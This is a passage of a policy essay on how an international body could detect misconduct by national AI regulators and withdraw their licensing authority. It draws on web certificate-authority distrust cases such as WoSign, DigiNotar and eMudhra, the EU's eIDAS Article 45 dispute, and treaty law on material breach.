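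Compute accounting compares the work a data centre could have done with the work its operator has declared. Suppose a licence allows a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations in a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. Laboratories commonly achieve about half the peak rate in training, so the licensed run should take about 11 million chip-hours. If electricity meters show that all the chips were busy for 100 days, they worked for 24 million chip-hours. The other 13 million would be enough for a second, slightly larger run. The laboratory may have trained a model in secret, or it may have used its chips inefficiently. Baker and colleagues would therefore combine several kinds of measurement.

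A secret training run is primarily the laboratory's offence. Baker and colleagues suggest using a duty to report to judge whether a government was also involved. A host government should normally notice a violation on its territory before an international body does, so its failure to report one suggests complicity. The same reasoning applies to a regulator that had the meter readings and reported nothing, although its inspectors may simply have been overworked.

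Compute accounting could also show that a regulator had approved a larger training run than its remit allowed. It would be almost useless for detecting a skipped evaluation, because testing a model takes so much less computing power than training it that the missing computation would fall within the margin of error. It also works only in data centres that the auditors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a search by the research group Epoch AI, which concentrated on large sites and located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If a regulator ignored a hidden data centre instead of licensing it, auditors would have no licence to examine.

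Inspections need less new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often make up for technical tools that are not ready. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates visits to data centres as an established but invasive method. But an inspector who counts chips learns little about how an official made a decision. To judge the regulator, inspectors would have to visit its offices, as ICAO's auditors do in aviation, and read its files, correspondence and drafts.

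The regulator could alter its files before an inspection. As a precaution, it could be made to send the certifier a hash of the complete file on the day of signing. The hash would not reveal the contents, but it would no longer match if anybody later added a missing report. Surprise visits would help too. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can demand an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever used this power, so it is uncertain how a government would react. He also describes a gentler arrangement, in which the American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. A certifier could similarly place a permanent auditor inside each AI regulator, which would find it harder to conceal a pattern of favours than to hide one file.

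Whistleblowers could provide evidence of what people knew and who gave the orders, which files usually lack. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work against a determined government. A large AI project has hundreds of employees who might talk, but a licensing decision may involve only a handful of officials, who would be easy to identify and punish. To protect informants from surveillance, Baker and colleagues propose that all relevant staff regularly visit an office that the outside body controls, and stay for the same length of time, so that nobody stands out.

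Money might also persuade people to come forward. According to Scher, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Rewards can attract false accusations, so the certifier should pay only after confirming the claim with another source.

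Repeat evaluations, in which a second body retests a model, are the most direct check on lowered standards. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: confirming that both bodies tested the same model, protecting both sides' secrets, and having tests that work. The regulator could deal with the first by recording a hash of the model in the licence file.

There has been recent progress on keeping models and test questions secret during evaluations. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's older and smaller models, in which the evaluators never saw the model and Google never saw their questions. The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The enclave signs a hash of the software it is running, which both sides check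 before they send anything in. The evaluators get back only overall scores. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes publishing signed results from such enclaves in a public registry, which would let a certifier check whether an evaluation had taken place.

The protection fails if the cloud provider and the chip maker work together to break it. In the pilot that Trask and colleagues describe, Google owned the model and ran the cloud. That seems acceptable for a trial, but a government protecting its national champion might have influence over the laboratory, the cloud provider and the chip maker. The United Nations paper suggests neutral data centres, which the parties would build and guard jointly. These would cost more, but nobody would have to trust a rival's hardware.

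A failed repeat test does not prove that the regulator was lax, because the second body may have used a harder test or made a mistake. Suppose that the second body disagrees with one in ten honest decisions, and that these disagreements are independent of one another. If it retests four of a champion's models that were honestly approved, there is a 34 per cent chance of at least one disagreement, but only about a 0.4 per cent chance of three or more. The second body should also retest models from other laboratories. If those fail just as often, its test is probably stricter for everyone, and the regulator has not favoured the champion.

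### How much proof is enough

The proof required should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that leaving a bad regulator in place for three months would do nine times as much harm as suspending a good one for that long. Suspension is then better if the chance that the regulator is bad exceeds 10 per cent, the point at which the expected harms are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). Removal lasts longer and might drive the country out of the agreement. If removing a good regulator did as much harm as keeping a bad one, the certifier should be more than 50 per cent sure that the regulator is bad before removing it.

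Nobody could measure these harms precisely, and rivals would estimate them very differently. A 10 per cent standard would also be easy to abuse, since a hostile government can nearly always find grounds for that much suspicion. It would be tolerable only if suspensions ended automatically unless the certifier found more evidence.

Many findings will be ambiguous, and Baker and colleagues set out increasingly severe steps for handling them. The outside body first asks for an explanation, then investigates the facility or activity in question more closely, then asks for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, it can demand that the computers stop while it investigates, and the other parties can impose part of a penalty. A certifier overseeing an AI regulator could begin by asking for one missing report and end by suspending the regulator's authority over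 the largest runs.

At any of these steps, the regulator might refuse to cooperate on grounds of national security. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that an agreement can make the refusal itself a breach. An AI agreement should take the second approach, because some refusals will protect real secrets and presuming a violation would sometimes be unfair. The certifier would then only have to show that it had asked for the file and that the regulator had refused to open it, without having to prove that an evaluation never took place.

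## What happens to licences a removed issuer has already signed?

Removing a regulator can hurt laboratories that did nothing wrong. If cloud providers stop accepting its signatures, they may have to halt every training run it licensed, including those it examined properly. The people who decide on removals therefore tend to wait, as the Dutch government did while its own services still needed DigiNotar's certificates.

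When an issuer of web certificates makes a mistake, its customers may have to replace their certificates. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) describes two incidents in which HARICA, a certificate authority, broke its own issuing policy. Industry rules allow five calendar days to revoke certificates issued in this way, so administrators had to replace theirs quickly, and some had to do so after both incidents. Replacing an AI licence could take longer, because a laboratory might need a new safety evaluation, whereas a website can usually get a new certificate within minutes.

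### Rejecting everything at once

The harshest measure is to reject every document the issuer has signed. Browser makers can do this with a blocklist, which the browser checks before accepting a certificate. In the eMudhra case, Google blocked the eight weak public keys rather than individual certificates, so Chrome would also reject any other certificate containing one of those keys.

Blocking one certificate may not be enough, because several authorities can vouch for the same issuer. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* lists two other authorities that had signed certificates for the roots of WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority. A browser that deleted only WoSign's own roots could still have accepted its certificates because one of the other authorities vouched for it. If more than one international body certified AI regulators, cloud providers would have to block a removed regulator's key,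 whichever body had certified it.

Immediate rejection treats good and bad licences alike. It also cannot undo training, so a laboratory that has to stop halfway still has a half-trained model.

### Setting a cut-off date

With a cut-off date, software accepts documents the issuer signed before that date and rejects later ones. Existing holders can keep using their documents until they expire, then go to another issuer. According to its root programme policy, Google uses this method whenever it phases out a root certificate, and deletes the root once no valid certificates from before the date remain.

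A cut-off can follow a fairly technical breach. Firmaprofesional (2026), a Spanish certificate authority, reported that seven of its intermediate certificates broke Google's rule that such certificates be used only to identify websites. Google notified the company on 10 July 2026 and set a cut-off of 30 September. Firmaprofesional chose to withdraw its root certificate rather than ask for an exemption.

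Advance notice gives an issuer's customers time to move to another issuer, but it also lets them get new licences from the old one before the deadline. When Google announced the removal of the certificate issuers Chunghwa and NetLock, it acknowledged that website operators could delay the effect of the removal in this way. An AI regulator with two months' notice could sign a year's worth of licences for a laboratory it favours. A certifier should therefore set the cut-off for new licences no later than the day it announces the removal.

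A more basic weakness is that the issuer writes the date on each document. A digital signature does not stop the issuer from putting last month's date on a licence it signs today.

### How WoSign backdated its certificates

The certificate authority WoSign backdated website certificates. From 1 January 2016, the industry banned authorities from issuing certificates that used SHA-1, an old hash function that was no longer secure. Browsers enforced the ban by rejecting SHA-1 certificates with a start date on or after that day. Some customers had old equipment that could not handle the replacement, so they had a reason to want a certificate with an earlier date.

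Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom*, the report of its 2016 investigation, identified 62 suspicious certificates, all dated Sunday 20 December 2015. WoSign's other certificates of this type were nearly always dated on working days, during Chinese office hours, with a visible gap for lunch. The times on these 62 were spread over all 24 hours. Mozilla thought it highly unlikely that staff had worked all day and night that Sunday, and concluded that WoSign had created nearly all the certificates in 2016.

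Six of the certificates contained better evidence. Each included a timestamp from an independent public log, 10 to 28 days later than the date WoSign had written. One certificate dated 20 December, for example, had a timestamp of 18 January. On comparable WoSign certificates the gap was usually under three hours and never more than 51 hours. Because the timestamp was inside the certificate, WoSign must have signed the certificate after the log supplied the timestamp.

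WoSign admitted that it had issued these six improperly, but blamed delays and a software bug. It also accepted fault for two that a researcher had obtained by experimenting with an automated service. It maintained that the others were genuine.

The case of Tyro, an Australian payments company, made that hard to believe. Tyro's SHA-1 certificate expired on 7 June 2016, and a new one appeared in the public logs the next day. It came from StartCom, an Israeli authority that WoSign had secretly bought, and was also dated 20 December 2015. StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade on that date. Mozilla thought it more plausible that Tyro had run out of time in May than that it had bought the certificate six months early from an unfamiliar supplier.

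Mozilla nevertheless chose a cut-off date for WoSign and StartCom, because so many websites used their certificates. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) set it at 21 October 2016. Firefox would still rely on the date the issuer had written, but Mozilla blocked the SHA-1 certificates it knew to be backdated and threatened to remove both companies immediately and permanently if it found more backdating. Markham (2016), in *WoSign and StartCom*, invited public comment on the plan and jokingly declined to say how Mozilla would discover further backdating when somebody asked.

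Such a threat works only if the issuer fears getting caught and still has something to lose. WoSign had a reason to behave because it wanted to apply for readmission, but a regulator whose government had already decided to leave an AI agreement would have no such reason.

Whalley (2016), in *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, announced that Google's Chrome browser would accept a certificate with an older written date only if it also met Google's public logging policy or belonged to one of a limited set of known customers' websites. He warned that some customers' certificates would stop working.

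### Timestamps from independent logs

Chrome now applies a cut-off using timestamps from public logs instead of the date the issuer writes on the certificate. An authority sends each certificate to logs run by other organisations, and each log returns a signed timestamp. Chrome accepts a certificate from a removed authority only if its earliest timestamp falls on or before the cut-off, so the authority can no longer evade the cut-off by writing a false date. The Chrome Root Program used this method for eMudhra's second root in November 2026.

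The cut-off date can also be in the past. If an intruder is known to have broken in on 10 May, *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025) suggests a cut-off of 9 May, which would keep earlier certificates valid and block any the intruder made. The article reports that Chrome's removals of the authorities Entrust and GLOBALTRUST had caused no unexpected error pages for users. SSLMate had predicted that the Entrust removal would be more disruptive than intended.

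A dishonest log could help an issuer by backdating the timestamp as well. Ayer (2026) explained how auditors can catch this in *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*. A log stores its entries in sequence, so an entry dated weeks earlier than the one before it is suspicious. Backdating is harder to spot this way if it falls within the delay that logs are allowed before they publish an entry. Chrome could also require every timestamp on a certificate to precede the cut-off, so that several logs would have to collude.

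AI licensing could easily copy this arrangement. A cloud provider would refuse any licence without timestamps from, say, three logs in different countries. The regulator could keep the licence's contents private by sending the logs only a hash. But the timestamps would not reveal a skipped evaluation.

### Listing the documents that stay valid

The publisher signs an allow-list containing a hash of each existing document that software should continue to accept. The software rejects any document from the removed issuer whose hash isn't on the list, so the issuer can't get a new licence accepted by backdating it.

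In 2015 Adam Langley, a Google security engineer, announced that Chrome would stop recognising CNNIC's roots but would accept its existing certificates for a limited time by checking them against a public list. Firefox would check only the certificate's date, and Mozilla planned to publish a list of CNNIC's certificates just to help detect backdating. Google's approach is safer for AI because a backdated licence might be discovered only after the training run.

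A list of the removed issuer's licences that remain valid should identify each licence, not just the laboratory that holds it. Google's exception for WoSign's known customers covered their websites rather than individual certificates, so Chrome might still have accepted a backdated certificate for one of those websites. Similarly, if an AI list identified only approved laboratories, the removed issuer could backdate a second licence for one of them, covering a much bigger training run.

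An allow-list also depends on complete records. WoSign had once used an insecure method to check who controlled a website, and it gave Mozilla a list of the 72 certificates it said were affected. A customer then said his certificate was missing from the list. WoSign conceded that its system had not recorded the relevant detail, so it could not guarantee the list was complete. If Mozilla had built an allow-list by taking all of WoSign's certificates and removing the known bad ones, some bad ones would probably have stayed on it.

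### Narrowing the issuer's authority

A scope limit lets the issuer keep some of its powers. On the web, browsers compare a website's name with the names the issuer may still certify, as they did after the French and Indian incidents. In AI licensing, software could compare the size of a training run with a new maximum.

This works when the problem is confined to one area. WoSign proposed that browsers should let it serve only the Chinese market, but Mozilla refused because its users in China needed a trustworthy authority as much as anyone else. Dishonesty is also hard to confine, since a regulator that forged dates on licences for large runs might forge them on small ones too. A laboratory could also split a large run into parts that each fell below the limit.

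In *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, Google warned that it might impose scope limits on authorities that broke its rules while their removal was still under way. An AI certifier could make a similar threat to a regulator whose older licences were still in force.

### Approval by another issuer

The holder can also ask a different issuer to approve it. On the web this usually means buying a new certificate from a competitor, which checks that the customer controls the website before signing. eMudhra arranged to move its customers to other authorities this way. The software needs no special rule, because the new certificate leads back to an issuer it already trusts.

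For AI, a second regulator would have to examine the laboratory and sign a new licence with its own key. This protects better than the other measures because it replaces the doubtful judgement with a fresh one. It fails if no other regulator has the staff and legal authority to do this.

### When nobody can trust the issuer's records

The milder measures all depend on someone knowing which documents are genuine, and after the DigiNotar break-in nobody did. An intruder who can backdate documents can get around an ordinary cut-off date. The intruder can also add false licences to the records used to compile an allow-list, or forge licences that stay within a new scope limit.

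Independent logs would make the cut-off date reliable only if investigators could establish when the break-in began. If the intruder had deleted the evidence, investigators could not choose a safe date. eMudhra's keys had been weak since the company created them, so no earlier date was safe.

Approval by another issuer would still be possible, provided that it collected its own evidence.

### A training run licensed on 1 March

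Suppose a laboratory starts a 120-day training run on 1 March, the day its regulator licenses it. The run should end on 28 June. On 1 May an international certifier removes the regulator, but it doesn't yet know whether this licence was proper. The laboratory has trained for 61 days and has 59 left. Its chips cost $1 million a day, working or idle. The whole run needs 4 × 10^25 operations.

The table shows how each measure would apply to this invented case, assuming that checking the licence file for an allow-list takes ten days and a second regulator takes 30 days, with the run paused in the meantime.

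| Measure | What happens to the run | Who bears the cost | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rejection | It stops on 1 May, about half finished | The laboratory, which pays $1 million a day until it gets a new licence or gives up its chips | The half-trained model still exists, and the laboratory might continue on chips that do not check licences |
| Cut-off date of 1 May | It continues to 28 June | The public, if the model proves dangerous | An improperly licensed run finishes |
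| Allow-list | It pauses for ten days and ends on 8 July | The laboratory, which loses $10 million, and the certifier, which does the checking | The file may be false or incomplete |
| Scope limit of 10^25 operations | It stops on 1 May, having already used about 2 × 10^25 | Laboratories with large runs | Improper licences for smaller runs stay valid |
| Re-approval | It pauses for 30 days and ends on 28 July | The laboratory, which loses $30 million, and the second regulator | The second regulator may be careless or lenient |

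Laboratories regularly save copies of an unfinished model, so if a training run is stopped, they can normally resume from the latest copy once they have a valid licence. The main harm is delay, which could still be serious for a company racing its competitors.

The cut-off looks like the least disruptive option because it spares the laboratory and puts the risk on everyone the model might harm. Shorter licences would reduce that risk. If the regulator had issued 30-day licences and renewed them on time, the last one before its removal would expire on 29 May, with 30 days of training still to do. The laboratory would then need another issuer's approval to finish.

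An insurance fund could make certifiers less reluctant to act against regulators that break the rules. Laboratories would pay into the fund through their licence fees, and it would compensate those whose runs were stopped because of their regulator's misconduct. It should pay a laboratory only after a second regulator has found that the laboratory itself met the rules, since otherwise a laboratory could profit from skipping an evaluation.

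### Choosing a measure for each fault

A cut-off date suits an issuer whose past work is sound but whose future work is in doubt. This was true of many issuers recently removed on the web, which had kept breaking procedural rules but whose certificates were mostly accurate. A cut-off would also suit an AI regulator that had recently lost its experienced staff. But it would be a poor default for AI, because a certifier would often remove a regulator over a licence that was already in use, and a cut-off would leave that licence valid.

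If the regulator skipped a required evaluation for a licence, the certifier should reject that licence at once. It could put each of the regulator's other licences on an allow-list after checking that the evaluation results existed before the regulator signed it. With only a handful of licences in force, the certifier could do this before announcing the removal, so honest laboratories would not have to stop.

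If a regulator favoured a national champion, the champion's licences would need to be approved again, since a quick look at the file would probably find nothing wrong. Other laboratories could keep their licences, and a scope limit could stop the regulator from licensing any more of the largest runs. If the government ordered the regulator to sign, licences timestamped in the log before the order could remain valid. If nobody could date the order, a second regulator would have to review all the licences.

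If a signing key is stolen, everything signed with it must be rejected immediately. If an independent body had kept copies of the legitimate licences, the regulator could sign them again with a new key within days. Clerical errors rarely justify any of these measures.

### Could a second regulator finish in time?

In the example, a second regulator has 59 days before the run ends. Nobody has yet carried out such a review, so the timescales for other assessments are only rough guides. Hassabis's proposed standards body would have up to 30 days to test a finished model. EU supervisory bodies normally take up to three months to assess a trust service company, and the AI Act gives a replacement assessor up to 12 months. If the review began on 1 May, a 30-day review would leave 29 days of training, while a three-month review would finish on 1 August, more than a month after the run ended.

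The second regulator would have one advantage, which is that it could begin testing immediately, because the evaluation the laboratory skipped was of its previous model, which already exists. The regulator could also test the latest saved copy of the new model. This might reveal a danger early enough to act on it, though it would not show what the finished model could do.

Capacity could be a bigger obstacle than speed. Suppose the removed regulator had licensed five runs with the same dates, and the second regulator had one team that needed 30 days to review each one. The team would finish its first review on 30 May and its second on 29 June, a day after all five runs had ended. The laboratories might also refuse to show a foreign regulator their technical secrets, and agreeing terms of access could take most of the 59 days.

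The certifier should therefore name a substitute for every regulator in advance, and the substitute should have agreed terms of access and some knowledge of the laboratories. With that preparation, a basic review of one or two runs within 30 days seems feasible, but a thorough evaluation of several runs would probably take too long.

If the review is not finished, any run that lacks a required evaluation should stay paused. A laboratory that could keep training in the meantime would have a strong reason to delay the inspectors until 28 June.

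## Who should be able to remove a national regulator?

In the example of the training run licensed on 1 March, an international certifier could remove a regulator. States would have to agree to give it that power, and they have other options. They could leave the decision to the cloud and chip companies that rely on the licences, much as browser makers make the equivalent decision for the web. They could vote on each case, or each state could decide alone which foreign regulators to accept.

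The closest precedent is an EU dispute from 2021 to 2024, in which browser makers and governments argued over whether a private company may reject an issuer that a public authority has approved.

### The dispute over Article 45

The eIDAS Regulation, which governs the EU's trusted lists, provides for a "qualified" website certificate that names the person or company running the site. Only an issuer on a national trusted list can grant one. Few websites adopted these certificates after 2014, according to *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues, 2025). In June 2021 the European Commission proposed a new Article 45, which would require browsers to recognise the certificates and show users the owner's name.

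A qualified certificate can also secure the connection to a website, so a false one could expose what visitors send, as happened in the DigiNotar case. Browser makers feared that they would have to accept certificates for any website in the world from any issuer that one of 27 governments had approved, and that they would no longer be able to remove an issuer that abused its position.

Mozilla warned that the proposal would force browsers to suspend the rules of their root programmes and make it harder for them to resist authoritarian governments. EFF, an American digital rights group, objected that a version adopted by the EU's member governments would require browsers to keep state-approved issuers even if they were unsafe. More than 500 scientists signed an open letter against the plan.

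In the *Industry Joint Statement on Article 45 in the EU's eIDAS Regulation* (2023), Mozilla, Cloudflare, the Linux Foundation and others argued that browsers might have to accept certificate issuers they had already removed for repeated failures. Under the regulation, they said, browsers could not demand extra safeguards, such as public logging, without ETSI's approval. A browser could remove an issuer temporarily, but a national supervisor could order it to put the issuer back. They also argued that one government's mistake would affect people in every other member state.

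The European Signature Dialog (ESD), a lobby group for European certificate issuers, accused Mozilla's campaign of spreading misinformation. According to iTnews Asia's *EU row over certificate authority mandates continues*, ESD argued that ordinary certificates leave users unsure who is collecting their personal data. ESD (2023) also pointed out that Mozilla was the only browser maker that signed the joint statement, and that Firefox had 3 per cent of the market.

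Firefox's market share has no bearing on whether Mozilla was right. Supporters argued more convincingly that a few mostly American companies have the power to decide which European issuers can do business on the web, with no public authority to overrule them. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it polices its competitors. A company that judges its rivals needs to rely on public evidence even more than a neutral body would.

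Dikshit and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on both sides, but could not recruit anyone from a browser maker or the Commission. They counted nine main arguments for the new rules and eleven against, many of which depended on how the EU would put the law into practice. They considered the feared interception plausible and noted historical precedents, but thought public logs would help expose it. They found no evidence that the new certificates would make the market more competitive.

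### What the final law allows

The revised regulation took effect on 20 May 2024. Browsers must recognise qualified website certificates and display the owner's identity in a user-friendly way. Article 45a forbids browser makers from taking measures contrary to these duties unless they have "substantiated concerns" about a security breach or a loss of integrity, in which case they may take precautionary measures against an identified certificate or set of certificates (Better Regulation, *Article 45a Cybersecurity precautionary measures*, 2024).

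The procedure has four steps:

1. The browser maker blocks the certificates, without needing anyone's permission.
2. It explains its concerns and its measures in writing, without undue delay, to the Commission, the national supervisory body, the issuer and the certificate's holder.
3. The supervisory body investigates.
4. If the supervisory body decides not to withdraw the certificate's qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end the measures.

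The last step is milder than the order the industry statement predicted. But browser makers must still recognise the certificate, so one that ignored the request would probably be breaking the law.

The regulation's introductory recitals, published on EUR-Lex, limit precautionary measures to exceptional circumstances and require them to be necessary and proportionate. They also leave browser makers free to choose the technology they use to secure websites and encrypt traffic. This only partly reassured critics, because a recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

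The exception suits emergencies like the discovery of eMudhra's weak keys. It would be much harder to apply to an issuer like Entrust, which Google removed without citing a break-in. An AI treaty that copied Article 45a would let a cloud provider reject a licence signed with a stolen key, but probably not a regulator it no longer trusted.

Article 45a also sends the complaint to the authority that approved the issuer, which is awkward even when the issuer is a private company. If the accused issuer were a national AI regulator, it would be investigating itself, so the complaint would have to go to someone outside the country.

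### How browsers have applied it

Engineers have since resolved part of the dispute by separating a website's identity from its security. An ETSI standard published in early 2025 allows two designs. In the first, one certificate covers both identity and security, and its issuer must be on both a national trusted list and the browser's list. In the second, the website has an ordinary certificate for security and a separate qualified certificate for identity. The website links them by using the qualified certificate's key to sign a statement that identifies the ordinary one.

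With the second design, the browser secures the connection under its own rules before it consults the EU's lists about the owner's name. If a government ordered an issuer to produce a false identity certificate for Gmail, an attacker could not use it to read anyone's email without also obtaining an ordinary certificate from an authority the browser trusts. At worst, the browser might display a false owner's name for a site the attacker already controlled.

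The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) adopts this standard for certificates used in browsers from 6 January 2027 and repeats the assurance about browser makers' freedom. In October 2025 Bitkom (2025), a German industry association, had argued that European issuers should not have to join browsers' root programmes. The second design partly meets this demand, since an issuer can stay outside the programmes, but its customers still need an ordinary certificate from an authority inside them.

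Browser makers now keep a second list for these issuers. *Populate EUTL in TrustStoreChrome*, from Chromium, the software project behind Chrome, describes how the project added the contents of the EU's trusted lists to comply with the revised law. Mozilla's *include qwac trust anchors* records a similar addition to Firefox 146.

Mozilla then switched the feature on by default in Firefox 153 for desktop but not for Android, according to its *enable QWACs by default on desktop*. MDN's *Firefox 153 release notes for developers* (2026) gives the release date as 21 July 2026. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) presents the change as preparation for upcoming EU requirements.

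Google has continued to act against European issuers on its ordinary list, including NetLock and Firmaprofesional, under its own root programme policy. Browser makers have therefore kept much of the power they feared losing, at least over ordinary certificates. Article 45a appears untested, so it is unclear what would happen if a browser maker and a national supervisor disagreed about a qualified certificate.

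AI licensing could borrow the web's use of separate checks. A cloud provider might have to accept a foreign licence as proof that the home government had approved a training run, but could also demand a signed report from the evaluators. The checks would be harder to separate than on the web, because the provider must either run the training or refuse. If it could refuse for any reason, the duty to recognise licences would be of little use to a laboratory.

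### Leaving it to cloud and chip companies

The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposed Article 45, made a good case for letting relying parties decide. Browser makers' businesses depend on trustworthy certificates, so a bad issuer hurts them more directly than it hurts government officials. They also apply the same rules worldwide, while a government's authority stops at its border. Browser makers can act quickly too, as the eMudhra case showed.

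Cloud providers would have much worse incentives, because they earn money from a training run whichever regulator approved it. Some of the largest also develop frontier models or invest in companies that do, so they could hurt a competitor by casting doubt on its regulator. Cloud providers' engineers understand large training runs, but the providers have no right to read a regulator's files.

Removal by private companies is also weaker for AI because a laboratory needs only one cloud provider, while a website needs a certificate that all the popular browsers accept. Chrome alone can make a certificate issuer almost useless by refusing its certificates. If five cloud providers each had an 80 per cent chance of rejecting a bad regulator's licences, and decided independently, the chance that all five would reject them would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The laboratory would therefore have a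 67 per cent chance of finding somewhere to train.

Chip makers are in a stronger position because there are so few of them. If a leading manufacturer built licence checks into its chips, its decision to reject a regulator could affect data centres run by many companies. But its home government could tell it which regulators to reject, just as governments already restrict chip exports. The Europeans' complaint about American browser makers would then be stronger, because neither an American nor a Chinese manufacturer would be likely to remove its own country's regulator.

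Companies are best suited to a limited emergency role. A provider with concrete evidence of a forged licence or a stolen key should be able to pause the run at once and notify the certifier. If the certifier does not confirm the problem within, say, a week, the provider should have to accept the licence again.

### Giving the power to an international secretariat

A permanent secretariat could employ people who know how to assess both models and regulators, and its staff would have no commercial interest in training runs. It would see files from many countries, so it could tell whether one regulator was unusually lenient. It could also suspend a regulator within days, without calling a meeting of governments.

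States have been reluctant to give international officials this much power, as the limits on ICAO's auditors show. A secretariat that could shut down a national AI programme would be far more threatening, especially to the countries with the most advanced laboratories.

Its members could also put pressure on its leaders. In April 2002 member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, after a campaign by the United States. The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the following year that the dismissal had been unlawful, but he did not return to the job. A secretariat head who expected similar treatment might give a powerful country's regulator another warning instead of removing it.

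Fixed terms and guaranteed funding would help, as would a rule that no official works on a case involving their own country. The secretariat could still make mistakes, and governments would want a way to correct them.

### Putting it to a vote

A vote of member states would give a removal more political authority than a secretariat's decision would. Governments that had voted for removal would find it harder to keep accepting the regulator's licences. Unlike secretariat officials, they would also have to answer at home for the economic costs.

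Governments are poor judges of evidence against their friends. If they voted on whether to remove a national regulator, countries with their own laboratories might welcome the removal of a competitor's regulator, while countries that rented computing power from the accused state would want its regulator to keep the right to issue licences. Governments could easily end up trading votes for favours on unrelated subjects.

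The voting rule matters as much as who votes. Suppose an agreement has 20 members, the accused state cannot vote, and removal needs two-thirds of the other 19. Removal would then take 13 votes, so seven states could block it. A consensus rule would be worse, because one ally could protect the regulator. Sending the case to the UN Security Council would let either the United States or China veto the removal.

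One solution is to reverse the vote, so that the secretariat's decision takes effect unless 13 of the 19 states vote against it. The accused state would then need 13 supporters instead of seven. Under the World Trade Organization's stronger version of this rule, a ruling in a trade dispute takes effect unless every member, including the country that won, agrees to reject it. For AI, a two-thirds vote seems preferable, because states should be able to reverse a badly mistaken removal without the consent of the state that asked for it.

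### Letting each state decide

No international body can make a government trust a regulator. A state that believes a foreign licence is dangerous will probably refuse to allow training under it on its own territory, whatever a treaty requires. Letting each state decide which foreign regulators' licences to accept takes account of this. It also avoids vetoes and lets a capable regulator act quickly, as Europe's aviation agency did with Pakistan's airlines.

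Small countries would struggle to assess foreign regulators and would probably copy a larger ally. A government could also use safety as a pretext to keep out foreign competitors. As with cloud providers, a laboratory might need only one country that still accepted its licence, even if several others had turned it away.

The table compares the four options. Its entries are inferences, since nobody has yet removed an AI regulator.

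| Who decides | Speed | Expertise | Political abuse | Conflict of interest | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and chip companies | Hours | Good on computing, poor on regulators | Their home governments can pressure them | They sell computing power, and some build models | None, but one lenient provider can undo a removal |
| Secretariat | Days to suspend, months to investigate | Good, if it can inspect | Members can threaten its budget or leaders | Small, if staff avoid cases from their own countries | None, unless a board must approve |
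| Vote of member states | Probably months | Depends on somebody else's report | Allies can vote together | Voters may have rival laboratories | A minority can block, or one state under consensus |
| Each state for itself | Days | Good in a few countries | Easy to disguise protectionism as safety | Same as for a vote | None, but one lenient state can undo a removal |

The secretariat looks like the best body to make the main decision on removal, provided that a large majority of states can overturn it. Companies would keep the power to pause suspicious runs for a few days. Each state could refuse a licence on its own territory, but it should have to give the secretariat its reasons, just as browser makers must give reasons under Article 45a. According to iTnews Asia, ENISA suggested a similar arrangement for the web in 2022, in which browsers could reject individual bad certificates and a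 transparent body would handle distrust.

### What treaty law allows after a serious breach

If an AI treaty had no removal procedure, states would have to rely on general international law. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers "material breach", which means an unjustified rejection of the whole treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. Knowingly licensing a laboratory that skipped a required safety evaluation would probably qualify, but putting the wrong date on a licence would not. A national regulator is part of its state, so the state would be responsible for what the regulator did.

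When one party to a multilateral treaty commits a material breach, the others have several options:

- All the other parties can agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty, either with the offender or altogether.
- A state that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- Any other party can suspend the treaty for itself, if one state's breach radically changes everybody's position.

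The first option gives every ally of the offender a veto. The second would suit a state that could show particular harm, such as an attack using the improperly licensed model. The third exists mainly for agreements such as disarmament treaties, where one state's cheating can endanger all the rest. An AI treaty might well be such an agreement, but using the third option could make matters worse. Suppose Ruritania's regulator licenses a dangerous training run, and a neighbour responds by suspending the treaty for itself. The neighbour would then be free to train its own models without licences, and Ruritania's run would continue.

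These remedies are also slow. Under Article 65, a state must notify the other parties in writing and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object. The laboratory in the earlier example needed 59 days to finish its training run. If any party objects, the states must seek a peaceful settlement. China is a party to the convention. The United States has signed but never ratified it, although it accepts many of the rules as customary law.

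Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets treaties set their own rules on breach, and an AI treaty should do so. Removing a regulator from the list would then be part of carrying out the treaty, so everyone's other obligations would continue. The regulator's state would still have to report its large training runs and admit inspectors at the time when other countries would most want the information.

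### Notice, hearing, appeal and return

A regulator accused of improper licensing and the laboratories concerned should receive a written notice that identifies the licences in doubt, the rule the regulator allegedly broke and the evidence. Google explained in a notice to certificate authorities that when it announces that it will remove an authority, it tells website operators how to test the effect on their sites beforehand. An AI certifier could likewise send cloud providers a draft of its new list of approved regulators, so they would know which training runs they might have to stop.

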